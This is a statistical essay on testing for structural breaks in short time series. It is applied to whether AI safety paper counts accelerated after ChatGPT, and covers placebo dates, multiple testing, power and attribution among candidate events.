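Christiano tested American output for a break at every quarter from early 1949 to mid-1987. The F statistic had five separate peaks above the textbook 5% critical value of 3.1, in 1950, 1965, 1973, 1980 and 1981. He mentions three events that could have changed the trend: the tax cut of 1964, the oil shock, and the financial deregulation of the 1980s. Every peak except the first is close to one of these events, though the 1973 peak falls in the second quarter, before the oil embargo began that October.

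To find out how high F can get by chance, Christiano generated 2,000 artificial series with no break. Half of them return to a trend and half have a unit root. The table shows the value of F that only 5% of the artificial series exceeded, depending on how the analyst chooses the date:

| Choice of date | Series that return to a trend | Series with a unit root |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook value, fixed date | 3.1 | 3.1 |
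| Fixed date in the middle of the series | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Best date in 1973–78 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Best date in the 1970s | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Best date in the whole series | 10.2 | 12.7 |

The textbook critical value is too low even for a fixed date, because output depends strongly on its recent past. Searching for the date raises the correct value much further. An analyst who searched every date but kept the textbook value would find a break in at least 98% of series that have none. An analyst who searched only the six years from 1973 to 1978, using the correct critical values for a fixed date, would still find a false break about 20% of the time.

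The largest F in the real data was 6.14, for early 1950. If output returns to a trend, this F has a p-value of 0.005 if the date was fixed in advance, but more than 0.40 if the analyst chose the best of all dates. The F for 1973 was 3.17. Its textbook p-value is 0.045, but the p-value is between 0.40 and 0.60 if the analyst chose the best date in 1973–78, and between 0.60 and 0.75 if the analyst chose the best date in the 1970s. Christiano concluded that there was no statistical evidence of a break in post-war output. He tested only that series and accepted that Perron's results for others might survive the same correction.

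*Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock* (Zivot and Andrews, 1992) repeated Perron's analysis on his data but estimated the break date from the data instead of assuming it. It found less evidence against a unit root than Perron had. FORRT's *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The evidence became weaker for many series but stronger for several, including industrial production and both real and nominal output. A result that still holds after a search for the break date is more convincing than the same result at an assumed date, because it doesn't depend on someone's choice of date.

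Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007) defend Perron's approach in *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*. They argue that history can often supply a break date independently of the series, and that a test using this information has more power than one that ignores it. They also object that Zivot and Andrews's null hypothesis allows no break. Perron wanted to know whether fluctuations fade once we allow for a break, so his test allows one whether or not the series has a unit root. Zivot and Andrews's test can be unreliable when a series has both a unit root and a break. But they concede that treating the break date as known is the most controversial assumption, and that Perron's critical values no longer apply if the date was chosen by a systematic search.

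Whether a date comes from outside the data depends on why people remember the event. The oil shock is visible in oil prices without output data. But many events could have changed the trend, and economists paid more attention to 1973 than to 1964 partly because growth slowed in the 1970s. ChatGPT's release is more plausibly an outside date, since it would be famous even if the number of safety papers had stayed flat. However, it is one of many candidates, and the delay before it would affect the number of papers is unknown.

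### Ten months with events

The usual candidate events for AI safety, from *Superintelligence* to the 2023 statement on extinction, fall in ten different months. Suppose each event could start to affect the field at any time in the 24 months beginning with its own. If GPT-3 is dated to June 2020, these windows cover July 2014 to February 2018 and February 2019 to April 2025. That is 119 of the 144 months from 2014 to 2025, so there is an 83% chance that at least one event could be used to explain a break at a random date.

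An event shortly before a break is therefore weak evidence that the event caused the break. Even if every break caused by an event fell inside that event's two-year window, such a break would be only 1 / 0.83 = 1.2 times as likely as a random break to have an event before it. If someone had named a single event before seeing the data, with the same window, the ratio would be 144 / 24 = 6.

For N events, each with a window of length w, in a period of length T, the expected coverage is:

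1 − (1 − w/T)^N

A random month has a probability of 1 − w/T of falling outside any one window. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the dates of the events are independent, and the formula also ignores windows that run past the end of the period. For ten events it gives results close to the actual coverage:

| Window | Months covered | Actual coverage | Coverage by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
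| 6 months | 51 | 35% | 35% |
| 1 year | 83 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 years | 119 | 83% | 84% |

The dates aren't independent. The pause letter of March 2023, for example, was partly a reaction to ChatGPT and its successors. When events cluster, their windows overlap, so they cover less of the period than the formula predicts. Evenly spaced events cover more, and ten evenly spaced two-year windows would cover the whole period.

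Someone who finds a break can also add events to the list afterward. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from June 2017, and its window would fill the gap in 2018. The window for the first reasoning models, from September 2024, would cover the rest of 2025. Adding both raises the coverage to 96%.

Even without these additions, every year from 2014 to 2025 can be matched to at least one event if a response can appear in the same calendar year as the event or in either of the next two. Studies have dated the acceleration of AI safety to 2015, 2016, 2020, 2023 and 2024, and any other year in the period would have matched an event equally well.

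### How many tests are there?

The event is only one of the choices. Suppose an analyst can choose from ten event months, lags of zero, one or two years, six published series, two scales (counts or logarithms) and three starting years. That makes:

10 × 3 × 6 × 2 × 3 = 1,080 combinations

Many of these tests are duplicates, because in a yearly series the event and the lag matter only in setting the first affected year. The 30 pairs of event and lag give 12 different years, which leaves 432 tests. If nothing had changed and the tests worked as intended, about 22 would be significant at the 5% level. Some series are too short to test every year, which reduces the number of tests, but the analyst could also choose to test for a jump, a new growth rate, or both, which increases it.

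This can cause problems even when an analyst runs only a few tests, because they can look at a chart first and test only the combinations that look promising.

The safety papers at the three large conferences show how much the choices matter. The next table gives the p-values for all three shapes of break at each usable date, using the counts for 2019–2025:

| First affected year | Logarithms: jump | Logarithms: new growth rate | Logarithms: both | Counts: jump | Counts: new slope | Counts: both |
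|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2022 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 2023 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 2024 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

On the log scale, only one of the 12 tests, the jump in 2024, is significant. With 12 tests we would expect 0.6 significant results by chance, so one is unremarkable.

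With raw counts, four of the 12 tests are significant. Someone who wanted to show that ChatGPT had an immediate effect could report the result for 2023 (p = 0.002). But steady percentage growth would also produce a significant result in a test on raw counts.

### Three studies with placebo dates

A placebo date is a date with no relevant event. If a method finds breaks at placebo dates as easily as at the date of the event, then finding a break at the event is little evidence that the event changed the trend.

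*Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (Brogly and McElroy, 2025) analysed 451 million headlines and link captions published by 26,212 news websites from September 2016 to June 2023. Brogly and McElroy measured 175 features of grammar and vocabulary, such as pronoun use, and tested each for a lasting change in slope after the release of ChatGPT and of Microsoft's Copilot. They used the dates of earlier language models as controls: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model that the public could never use.

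The paper excluded 91 features that changed after ChatGPT or Copilot but also after at least one of the controls. Only 13 features passed, while 44 showed no lasting change. The paper doesn't account for the other 27 of its 175 features. Even the 13 are doubtful. With 175 features and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about nine significant results for ChatGPT. The table of the 13 also seems to mark seven of them as having changed after GPT-3 or Gopher, in which case only six passed both of these controls.

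Without the controls, an analyst could have reported that ChatGPT changed more than a hundred features of the news. So many false breaks probably appeared because the regressions used straight-line baselines and did not correct for autocorrelation. With 708 days of data, even a small bend in the trend can then produce a statistically significant break at almost any date.

The controls have weaknesses too. GPT-3 came out in June 2020, when the pandemic had already changed what the news covered, so its date overlaps with another major event. Gopher was announced in December 2021, only a year before ChatGPT. If the data for the Gopher test ran to June 2023, a real effect of ChatGPT could have shown up as a change after Gopher, and the control would have led to that effect being wrongly ruled out.

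Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, looked for a break in the relationship between American AI patents and Google searches for AI terms. They tested each month of 2022 as a possible break date, using the 12 months before and the 12 months after. For each month, they scored how much separate models for the two halves improved predictions over one model of the whole period. Four of the months contained a milestone: the image generators DALL-E 2 (April) and Stable Diffusion (August), the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October), and ChatGPT (November). The other eight were placebo months.

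February, a placebo month, ranked first with a score of 0.36. ChatGPT's month ranked 11th of 12 with −3.71, which means the separate models predicted worse than the single one. The milestones averaged −2.09 and the placebo months −2.26. Rafe and Das write that no milestone ranked in the top three, but DALL-E 2 is second in their table.

This result shows that their method could not pick out ChatGPT, but ChatGPT may still have had an effect. Neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 months, and every window includes at least one month after ChatGPT's release, so the placebo months aren't a clean comparison. American patent applications usually become public about 18 months after filing, and the data end in December 2023, so most inventions that ChatGPT inspired would have appeared too late to be counted. Rafe and Das call the analysis exploratory and acknowledge its limited power.

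With so few dates, even ranking first would have been weak evidence. If the event had no effect and the dates are otherwise alike, each date is equally likely to rank first, so the lowest possible p-value with 12 dates is 1/12, or about 0.08. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 20 dates. The conference papers have four usable dates, so their lowest possible p-value is 0.25.

*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) has the strongest result in favour of a break in November 2022. Hubarava and Ineichen studied 638,937 abstracts of preprints in AI, quantitative biology, statistics and medicine, up to April 2026. They estimated how much the slope of each of 76 features changed in November 2022, then repeated the estimate for five features with placebo dates in January 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. The medical preprints began in 2019, so January 2021 was the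 only placebo date they could use for medicine.

The placebo dates often gave changes in the same direction, but November 2022 gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was syllables per word in statistics abstracts, where January 2021 gave a larger change. Hubarava and Ineichen interpret the placebo changes as a sign that writing was already shifting before ChatGPT.

A single break in November 2022 could also have produced them. Hubarava and Ineichen do not say whether they ended the placebo series before ChatGPT's release. If the series ran to April 2026, the line after each placebo date had to fit both the old trend and the new one, so it would show part of the later change. For a series with one bend, that part is u²(3 − 2u), where u is the fraction of the period after the placebo date that also comes after the real break. The calculation assumes equal weight for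 every month and the same scale for every date. This is how it compares with the estimates for the word "across" in AI abstracts:

| Date tested | Estimated change | Relative to November 2022 | Expected from one bend in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 2.98 | 49% | 38% |
| January 2019 | 3.65 | 60% | 47% |
| January 2020 | 4.19 | 69% | 58% |
| January 2021 | 4.80 | 79% | 73% |
| November 2022 | 6.10 | 100% | 100% |

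The two patterns are similar enough that the later change may account for most of the apparent earlier drift. Ending the placebo series in October 2022 would show whether it does.

The 19 of 20 result is weaker evidence than it looks, however. For each kind of feature, Hubarava and Ineichen displayed the one with the largest average change in November 2022, which favours that date in any comparison. November 2022 was also the last date they tried. If the change in writing sped up by more each year, the last date would have the largest estimate, whichever date it was. Testing placebo dates in 2023 and 2024 would show whether the estimates peak at ChatGPT's release or keep rising after it.

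### Remedies for past and future events

The best protection is to register the analysis publicly before anyone can see the outcome. A useful plan specifies the event, the first period it should affect, the series, the scale, the shape of the break and the threshold for success. This is no longer possible for ChatGPT and the published series, because anyone writing a plan now already knows about the jump in 2024.

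Researchers can still register their analysis plan after choosing the event. Czuma's registered plan for the em-dash study stopped him from choosing the most favourable version of the analysis afterwards, but it couldn't prevent the choice of topic from depending on what people had already noticed.

This problem is easier to avoid with future events. A safety paper takes months to write and review, so researchers can register a plan after an event but before it first affects the conferences. A public list of candidate events, updated every month without looking at paper counts, would also stop people from adding events later to explain a break.

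For past events, analysts can still report every date, lag, scale and shape they tried. This takes very little effort, and it lets readers see that only one of 12 tests on the log scale was significant. But such a list leaves out the options an analyst rejected after glancing at the chart. Running every reasonable combination avoids that problem, though people can disagree about which are reasonable.

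Critical values that account for the search are also available for past events. Christiano suggests that researchers state the rule they used to choose the date, so that the same rule can be applied to simulated series with no break. If they can't state one, the safest assumption is that they searched every date, although he warns that this probably makes real breaks hard to detect. A simpler correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. For the 12 tests on the log scale, 12 × 0.04 gives about 0.5, so the jump in 2024 is no longer statistically significant.

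Neither correction fixes a bad baseline. The smallest p-value for the raw counts is about 0.0001. It stays far below 0.05 when multiplied by 24, the number of tests, but it is evidence only against a straight-line baseline.

The most promising way to test whether ChatGPT's release changed growth is to use a series that nobody has examined yet. Records of job advertisements, grant applications or doctoral theses on AI safety could cover the years around the release. An analyst could use the conference papers to choose the date and lag, register them, and only then collect the new data. The new series has to be separate from the old one, which rules out the ten-venue count because most of its papers come from the same three conferences.

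Future values of the old series are useful too, because different accounts of 2024 predict different numbers. For 2027, these are the forecasts from three models fitted to the papers accepted in 2019–2025:

| Model | Safety papers in 2027 |
|---|---|
| One constant growth rate, no break | 2,400 |
| One-time jump in 2024 | 2,100 |
| Lasting faster growth from 2024 | 6,800 |

All three forecasts have wide prediction intervals, but a count near 7,000 would still favour a lasting change in growth over a one-time jump, and nobody could have chosen the model to fit that count. A count near 2,000 would be evidence against lasting faster growth, but it wouldn't show whether there was a jump, because the first two forecasts are too close to tell apart.

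## How large must a break be for a short series to show it?

A test on seven yearly counts will miss most breaks of a plausible size, even if the analyst fixed the date in advance and chose the right baseline. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a break of a given size when there is one. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. We can calculate power before collecting data if we assume the number of observations, the amount of scatter and the size of the break.

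### A power calculation

Suppose a field grows by 25% a year, and we have five yearly counts before an event and five after it. The errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in log units. Safety papers at the three large conferences had about the same scatter around their 2019–2023 trend (0.24). To find the rise in growth that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time:

1. The standard error of a fitted slope is the scatter divided by √Σ(t − t̄)². For five consecutive years the sum is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the standard error is 0.25 / √10 = 0.079.
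2. The slope break is the difference between two such slopes, so its standard error is √2 × 0.079 = 0.112.
3. Ten observations minus four coefficients leave six degrees of freedom, for which the critical value is 2.45 standard errors. A break of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time, because half of the estimates would fall short. For 80% power we add 0.91, the 80th percentile of the same t distribution, which gives about 3.36.
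4. The break must therefore be 3.36 × 0.112 = 0.375 log units. Growth of 25% is 0.223 log units, and e^(0.223 + 0.375) = 1.82.

Growth would have to rise from 25% to 82% a year. With ten years on each side, the sum in the first step is 82.5 and the multiplier is 2.98, so a rise to 40% is enough. The same method gives the smallest one-time jump that we could detect reliably:

| Years on each side | Growth rate needed after the event | Jump needed |
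|---|---|---|
| 3 | 410% | 12 times the old trend |
| 5 | 82% | 3.0 times |
| 8 | 48% | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 40% | 2.0 times |
| 12 | 36% | 1.8 times |

The change in growth rate needed for detection shrinks quickly as the series gets longer. A longer series has more points and spans more time, so an error in one year tilts the trend line less. If the growth rate doubled from 25% to 50% a year, the test would detect the change 28% of the time with five years of data on each side of the break and 99% of the time with ten.

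Less scatter also makes a break easier to detect. With a scatter of 0.10, five years on each side would be enough to show a rise from 25% to 45%. The scatter in safety papers may shrink as the counts get larger.

The conference papers have only two complete years of data after 2023. With five years before the break and two after, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting faster growth only if growth rose from 72% to about 640% a year. It would have the same chance of detecting a one-time jump only if the number of papers more than quadrupled. If ChatGPT had doubled the number of safety papers from 2024 on, the test would have detected it only about 29% of the time.

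*Power Computations for Intervention Analysis* (2016) reports that power formulas for a break at a known date can be accurate even in moderately small samples. But the formulas require values for the scatter and autocorrelation, which are hard to estimate well from a short series.

### The lowest possible placebo p-value

An analyst can instead rank the event's date against placebo dates, but with k usable dates even a huge break cannot give a p-value below 1/k. With n observations and at least m on each side of the break, the number of usable dates is:

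k = n − 2m + 1

The minimum for the conference papers is 0.25 because the series has only seven counts, with at least two required on each side of the break. A series from 2010 to 2025 has sixteen counts. Requiring at least three on each side leaves eleven possible dates and a minimum of 0.09. The conference series would have to run from 2019 to 2041 to reach 0.05 with at least two counts on each side.

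Hubarava and Ineichen compared at most five dates for each feature of their abstracts, so the placebo p-value for a single feature could not be below 0.20.

A monthly series has many more usable dates. Seven years of monthly data, with at least a year on each side of the break, allow 61 dates, which lowers the minimum p-value to 0.016. But neighbouring dates share nearly all their data, so ranking first among them is much weaker evidence than ranking first among 61 unrelated dates.

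### Why monthly data help less than expected

Seven years contain 84 months, but those months are not 84 independent observations. For an average over a long series, the effective sample size is approximately:

n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

Here r is the autocorrelation between neighbouring months. If r is 0.8, 84 months carry as much information as 84 × 0.2 / 1.8 = 9.3 independent months. If r is 0.9, the equivalent is 4.4 months. Staff numbers probably have a high r, since most people employed in one month are still employed in the next.

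Yearly averages also keep most of the information about a slow trend. In the example with five years on each side, monthly data would mainly improve our estimate of the scatter. Even if we knew the scatter exactly, the multiplier would fall only from 3.36 to 2.80, and the growth rate needed after the event from 82% to 71%.

Regular cycles also increase the amount of data needed. Each of the three conferences accepts papers once a year, so a monthly count would be zero in at least nine months of the year. Preprints tend to cluster around submission deadlines, and fellowships often hire in yearly rounds. Modelling such a pattern can take eleven extra coefficients, which require several full years of data to estimate. *Evaluating the impact of the National Health Insurance Fund oncology benefits package*, a study of cancer treatment in Nairobi with 120 monthly observations, cites advice that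 seasonal series need more data for this reason.

Large shocks are also rare, however often the data are recorded. If the collapse of FTX reduced hiring for a year, a monthly series would show twelve low values, but they would all have one cause.

Researchers disagree about whether more frequent data are better. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) suggests collecting data more often when a study is short. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research* (Beard, Brown and Shahab, 2025) suggests combining months into quarters when data are noisy. Neither approach adds years to the series. Monthly data are most useful for dating a sudden change and measuring its lag.

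### What simulations found

Recommended minimum lengths for a series vary widely. Linden reports that Cochrane's EPOC group, which reviews research on health services, accepts studies with three observations on each side of an event. Other authors recommend six, eight or twelve on each side, or 50 to 100 in total. A yearly series could meet the EPOC minimum and still not reliably show a break unless growth rose from 25% to at least 410%.

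Linden simulated series of 10 to 100 observations, with 10,000 series for each combination of settings. With 20 observations and an autocorrelation of 0.5, a jump had to be about three times the standard deviation of the random noise for the test to have 80% power to detect it. With 50, it had to be 2.5 times. Series of 10 observations gave unreliable results, and some effects had to be up to four times as large as with 20 to reach the same power. Linden advises caution with fewer than 20 observations because a significant result may be a false alarm.

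Beard and colleagues used the same autocorrelation and longer series. To be detected 80% of the time, a jump had to be 1.8 standard deviations of the noise with 40 observations, 1.2 with 100 and 0.6 with 400. The values for short series are probably too low. With 40 observations, the test also reported a break in 17% of series in which the jump was only 0.1 standard deviations. A valid test at the 5% level should detect a jump that small only slightly more than 5% of the time, so most of these detections were probably false alarms.

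Turner and colleagues found a median jump of 1.5 standard deviations in 190 published series. With five independent observations on each side of the break, a test would detect a jump of that size about 16% of the time. The series they reviewed had a median of 48 observations, three times as many as a yearly AI safety series that starts in 2010.

*The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives more favourable results for short series. In its simulations of school tests, eight time points with 500 pupils were enough to detect a change of slope, and twelve with 1,100 pupils were enough to detect a jump. Testing more pupils helps when most of the scatter comes from differences between individuals, because these average out, but it doesn't remove a shock that affects everyone in the same year. Chance alone would typically change a count of 101 safety papers by about 10%, but the scatter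 around the trend was 24%.

All of these results assume a known break date. El-Shagi and Giesen (2010), in *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, compared several tests that search for the date, using simulated series of 100 observations, which economists consider a small sample. When a break was just large enough for a test at the known date to detect it about half the time, even the best search methods detected it less than 40% of the time. The CUSUM test did much worse. At the 10% level, it detected even the strongest breaks only about 25% of the time, while a test at the known date would have detected them about 95% of the time.

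Recent breaks can be even harder to detect. In the published version of the study, El-Shagi and Giesen (2013) report that the Nyblom test, which otherwise performed well, loses power when a break is close to either end of the series.

Economists also encounter breaks that matter in practice but are too small to detect reliably. In a preliminary draft, *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference*, Elliott and Müller (2008) discuss a study that found economically important changes in American monetary policy. They write that a formal test would detect changes of that size less than 25% of the time. In their own example, American productivity growth was about 1.1 percentage points higher after 1995, but their test found no significant break in 136 quarters of data.

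### When a test finds nothing

A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a trend continued. With five years on each side, a test would give a non-significant result 72% of the time if growth doubled from 25% to 50%, and 95% of the time if growth stayed the same. After such a result, someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.95) = 43%.

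To argue that a trend continued, we must decide how large a break would matter, then show that the confidence interval excludes breaks of that size. For the conference papers, the interval for a jump in 2024 runs from 0.75 to 6.7 times the old trend, so it excludes very little. Ten years of data on each side of the break would narrow the interval, but not always enough. Even if the estimated change in growth were zero, the interval would typically still include a rise in growth from 25% to 35% a year.

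Beard and colleagues recommend calculating the smallest effect that the available data could have detected. They warn that the common alternative, calculating power from the estimated effect, can be misleading because it mostly repeats the p-value. Power calculated this way nearly always looks low when the estimate is non-significant.

### When a test finds a break

Low power also makes the significant estimates too large. With five years on each side and the usual scatter, an estimated slope break must be at least 2.45 × 0.112 = 0.274 log units to be significant, which is equivalent to annual growth rising from 25% to 64%. If growth really rose to 50%, an accurate estimate would not be significant, and most of the significant estimates would be ones that chance had made too large.

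The last column of this table shows the average result among the significant estimates, calculated on the log scale:

| True change in growth | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 40% | 14% | 16% to 51% |
| 25% to 50% | 28% | 18% to 59% |
| 25% to 82% | 80% | 23% to 85% |

Chance makes the old growth rate look too low and the new one too high. For a true rise to 40%, the average significant estimate of the break is 2.3 times the true size on the log scale. The exaggeration almost disappears when power is high.

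On the log scale, the only significant result for the conference papers was a jump to 2.4 times the old trend. Given the scatter in that model, an estimated jump to less than about 2.2 times the trend would not have been significant, so the true jump, if there was one, was probably smaller than 2.4 times.

Having to estimate the break date makes the problem worse. Researchers often estimate the date, then treat it as known when they estimate the level or growth rate after the break. Elliott and Müller found that, for some break sizes and dates, 95% intervals calculated this way missed the true value at least 20% of the time. Testing first whether the break was significant made the errors substantially worse.

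### Adding a prior

A Bayesian estimate can reduce this exaggeration by combining the data with a prior for the size of the break. Suppose we think a jump is most likely to be near zero, with bell-shaped uncertainty of standard deviation τ in log units. If the data give an estimate with standard error SE, the combined estimate is:

data estimate × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

The larger the standard error, the closer the result moves to zero. For the conference papers, the model with both a jump and a new growth rate estimates the jump in 2024 as 0.80, or 2.2 times the old trend, with a standard error of 0.34. Three different priors give these results:

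| 95% range of the prior | Weight on the data | Combined estimate | 95% range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 times the old trend | 8% | 1.06 times | 0.9 to 1.3 times |
| 0.5 to 2 times | 51% | 1.5 times | 0.9 to 2.4 times |
| 0.14 to 7 times | 89% | 2.0 times | 1.1 to 3.9 times |

The jump estimated from the same seven counts varies from almost none to a doubling, depending on the prior. Only the widest prior gives a range that excludes the possibility of no jump. The calculation treats the standard error as known, although the data leave only three degrees of freedom to estimate it. Allowing for that uncertainty would make the prior matter even more.

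The probability that there was any jump also depends on the prior, but with a bell-shaped prior for the jump's size, centred on zero, these counts can multiply the odds of a jump by at most about four. A starting probability of 10% could rise to no more than about 30%, and one of 50% to no more than about 80%. Even these limits are too high, because we chose 2024 after seeing the count.

Stating the prior lets readers see how much of a conclusion comes from the data and substitute a prior of their own. A prior based on the history of science as a whole would be narrow, since Bornmann and colleagues found that growth changed by only a few percentage points between periods. One based on fast-growing topics in machine learning would be wider. Published estimates from other short series are a poor basis for a prior because they are often exaggerated.

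More data weaken the prior's influence, but slowly. With ten years of data on each side of the break and a scatter of 0.25, the middle prior in the table would still reduce the estimated jump by about 30% on the log scale.

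## Can a real break be assigned to one of several events?

Seven yearly counts cannot establish that the number of safety papers broke upward in 2024. If it did, the cause must have acted early enough to affect papers submitted between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, and several events happened early enough to do so.

### Five possible causes

ICLR's deadline for both its 2023 and 2024 conferences was 28 September of the previous year (ICLR, 2022; ICLR, 2023). ICML's deadlines came about four months later, and NeurIPS's in mid-May. By Silva and Oduro's counts, 24% of the papers that the three conferences accepted in 2023 were therefore due two months before ChatGPT's release, and the other 76% were due less than six months after it. The 2023 count could show only a very quick response. For the 2024 count, authors had between ten and eighteen months after the release to respond. ICLR's next deadline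 was 1 October 2024 (ICLR, 2024), so a response that began after May 2024 would first appear in the 2025 count.

These are the main candidates:

- **ChatGPT** (November 2022) could have drawn researchers' attention to safety, and it gave them a new kind of system to study.
- **GPT-4** (March 2023) could have convinced more of them that AI would soon be powerful enough to be dangerous.
- **Public statements**, such as the pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of May 2023, could have made the subject respectable.
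- **Open-weight models** made experiments cheaper. Researchers can download such a model, run it on their own computers and examine its internal workings. Meta released LLaMA, the first of an influential series, in February 2023.
- **Grants and training programmes** could have produced new researchers who published a year or more later. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field built on 323 dated events, lists $18.7 million in AI safety grants that the FTX Future Fund made between February and August 2022.

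### What the year of the break can tell us

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability we gave each event beforehand by the chance that the event would produce a break in 2024, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. As a simple example, we assume that exactly one of five events caused the break and give each a probability of 20% beforehand.

We also need a lag for each event, which is the time from the event until the first additional papers are ready to submit. Open-weight models could have a short lag because they help people who already have an idea for an experiment. Grants probably have a long lag because someone has to hire and train the researchers. We give each event a range of possible lags and treat every lag in that range as equally likely.

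A response first appears in the 2024 count if it begins between mid-May 2023 and mid-May 2024. With a lag of 6 to 24 months, a response to ChatGPT would begin during the 18 months from the end of May 2023. Of those months, 11.5 fall before mid-May 2024, so the chance that the response first appears in the 2024 count is 11.5 / 18 = 64%.

| Event | Date | Assumed lag | Chance of first appearing in 2024 | Probability afterwards (rounded) |
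|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Future Fund grants | Mid-May 2022 | 12–36 months | 50% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | End of November 2022 | 6–24 months | 64% | 24% |
| LLaMA | End of February 2023 | 3–18 months | 77% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | Mid-March 2023 | 6–24 months | 44% | 17% |
| Extinction statement | End of May 2023 | 6–24 months | 31% | 12% |

Each of the five events started with a probability of 20%, and no probability changed by more than nine percentage points. Someone who started with 50% for ChatGPT and 12.5% for each of the other four would raise ChatGPT only to 56%.

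Even the ranking of the events depends on the lags. If ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the statement each had a lag of 3 to 12 months, GPT-4 would come first with 25%. The statement would rise from last place to second with 24%, and ChatGPT would fall from second to fourth with 18%.

Preprints can narrow the timing because authors can post them without waiting for a conference. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, a keyword search of arXiv finds these numbers of safety papers:

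| Year | Safety papers on arXiv | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | |
| 2022 | 427 | 22% |
| 2023 | 890 | 108% |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% |

Growth rose sharply in 2023, a year before the jump at the conferences. If this means the response began between mid-May and December 2023, the extinction statement falls to 4% under the original lags, and the other four events range from 14% to 33%. However, a keyword search also counts authors who only adopted the vocabulary of safety, which ChatGPT made more common.

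The assumption of a single cause is also doubtful. Suppose the jump needed both the newcomers ChatGPT attracted and free models for them to experiment on. If either had been missing, there would have been no jump. The whole jump then depended on each of them, so we can't say what percentage was due to ChatGPT.

### Safety and ethics at the same conferences

A comparison series is one that shares the background growth of the series we care about but has less exposure to the event. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison series from the change in the main one. On the log scale:

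effect = (log safety after − log safety before) − (log comparison after − log comparison before)

Comparing two series works only if they would have moved in parallel without the event. Research on AI ethics is an obvious comparison for safety because it appears at the same conferences. Silva and Oduro found that ethics stayed at 5–7% of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Ethics papers increased 3.8-fold, from 318 to 1,213, while all accepted papers increased 2.9-fold and safety papers increased 38-fold.

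The comparison depends heavily on whether growth is measured in counts or logarithms. In raw counts, safety gained 1,248 papers and ethics gained 895, a difference of only 353. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) explains that two series can be parallel in logarithms but not in counts, or the reverse, and that theory often gives no basis for expecting one over the other. Logarithms make more sense here because the two fields started at such different sizes.

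Safety and ethics did not follow parallel trends before 2024 on either scale. Safety's share of accepted papers had already tripled between 2020 and 2023, or 45% a year, while the ethics share barely changed. We can allow for this by assuming the earlier difference in growth continued. At 45% a year, safety's share would have reached 3.1% in 2025, about half the actual 6.4%. That forecast relies on only two observations, so it is as uncertain as any other baseline from so short a series. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, notes that researchers are often unsure whether the parallel assumption holds even when they have much better data.

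The comparison is evidence against causes that would affect every field. Larger conferences cannot explain why safety's share rose, and neither can the use of chatbots to write papers faster, since ethics researchers can use them too. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked 168,553 authors and estimates that using a language model raised monthly preprint output on arXiv by 43% for authors with East Asian names and 26% for those with Caucasian names. Even the larger increase is far below the 266% growth in safety papers at the three conferences in 2024.

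People can move between AI safety and AI ethics, which makes ethics an imperfect comparison. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stay within one field, but that 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Each paper that moves from ethics to safety lowers the ethics count and raises the safety count. If 400 of the safety papers in 2025 would otherwise have been ethics papers, then without those moves safety would still have grown about five times as much as ethics, rather than ten times as much.

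None of this helps us choose among ChatGPT, the statements and safety grants. All of them could have raised safety more than ethics.

### Other fields as comparisons

For earlier dates, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, published in May 2026, compares 106,622 papers across five fields: general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web and information retrieval. All five grew faster after 2015. The Puerto Rico conference or the founding of OpenAI might explain why AI safety research accelerated in 2015 or 2016, but not why research on web search did too. A common cause such as deep learning is more likely, although the paper offers only conjectures about causes. Its data end in mid-2024, too early to test the jump that year.

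Research on language models is the closest comparison for 2024. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) grouped papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic. Reasoning, long-context modelling (models that process very long texts) and preference alignment each grew exponentially and passed 200 papers a year by 2025. Safety and robustness grew fastest, but new topics often grow fastest because they start with few papers.

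Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword counts show ten times as many papers on generative AI in 2025 as in 2022. The number of safety papers at the three conferences multiplied by 15.5 over the same period, only about 1.5 times as much. This comparison is rough because the two counts cover different conferences and use different methods, but the contrast with ethics is large. Most of safety's recent growth could be part of the boom in research on language models.

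However, this comparison measures only how much safety research outgrew other research on the same models. If ChatGPT caused the generative AI boom, and the boom produced safety papers, subtracting the growth in generative AI removes much of ChatGPT's effect. To estimate the whole effect, we need to compare safety research with a field that ChatGPT did not affect, and such fields are hard to find within AI.

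### Comparing topics within safety

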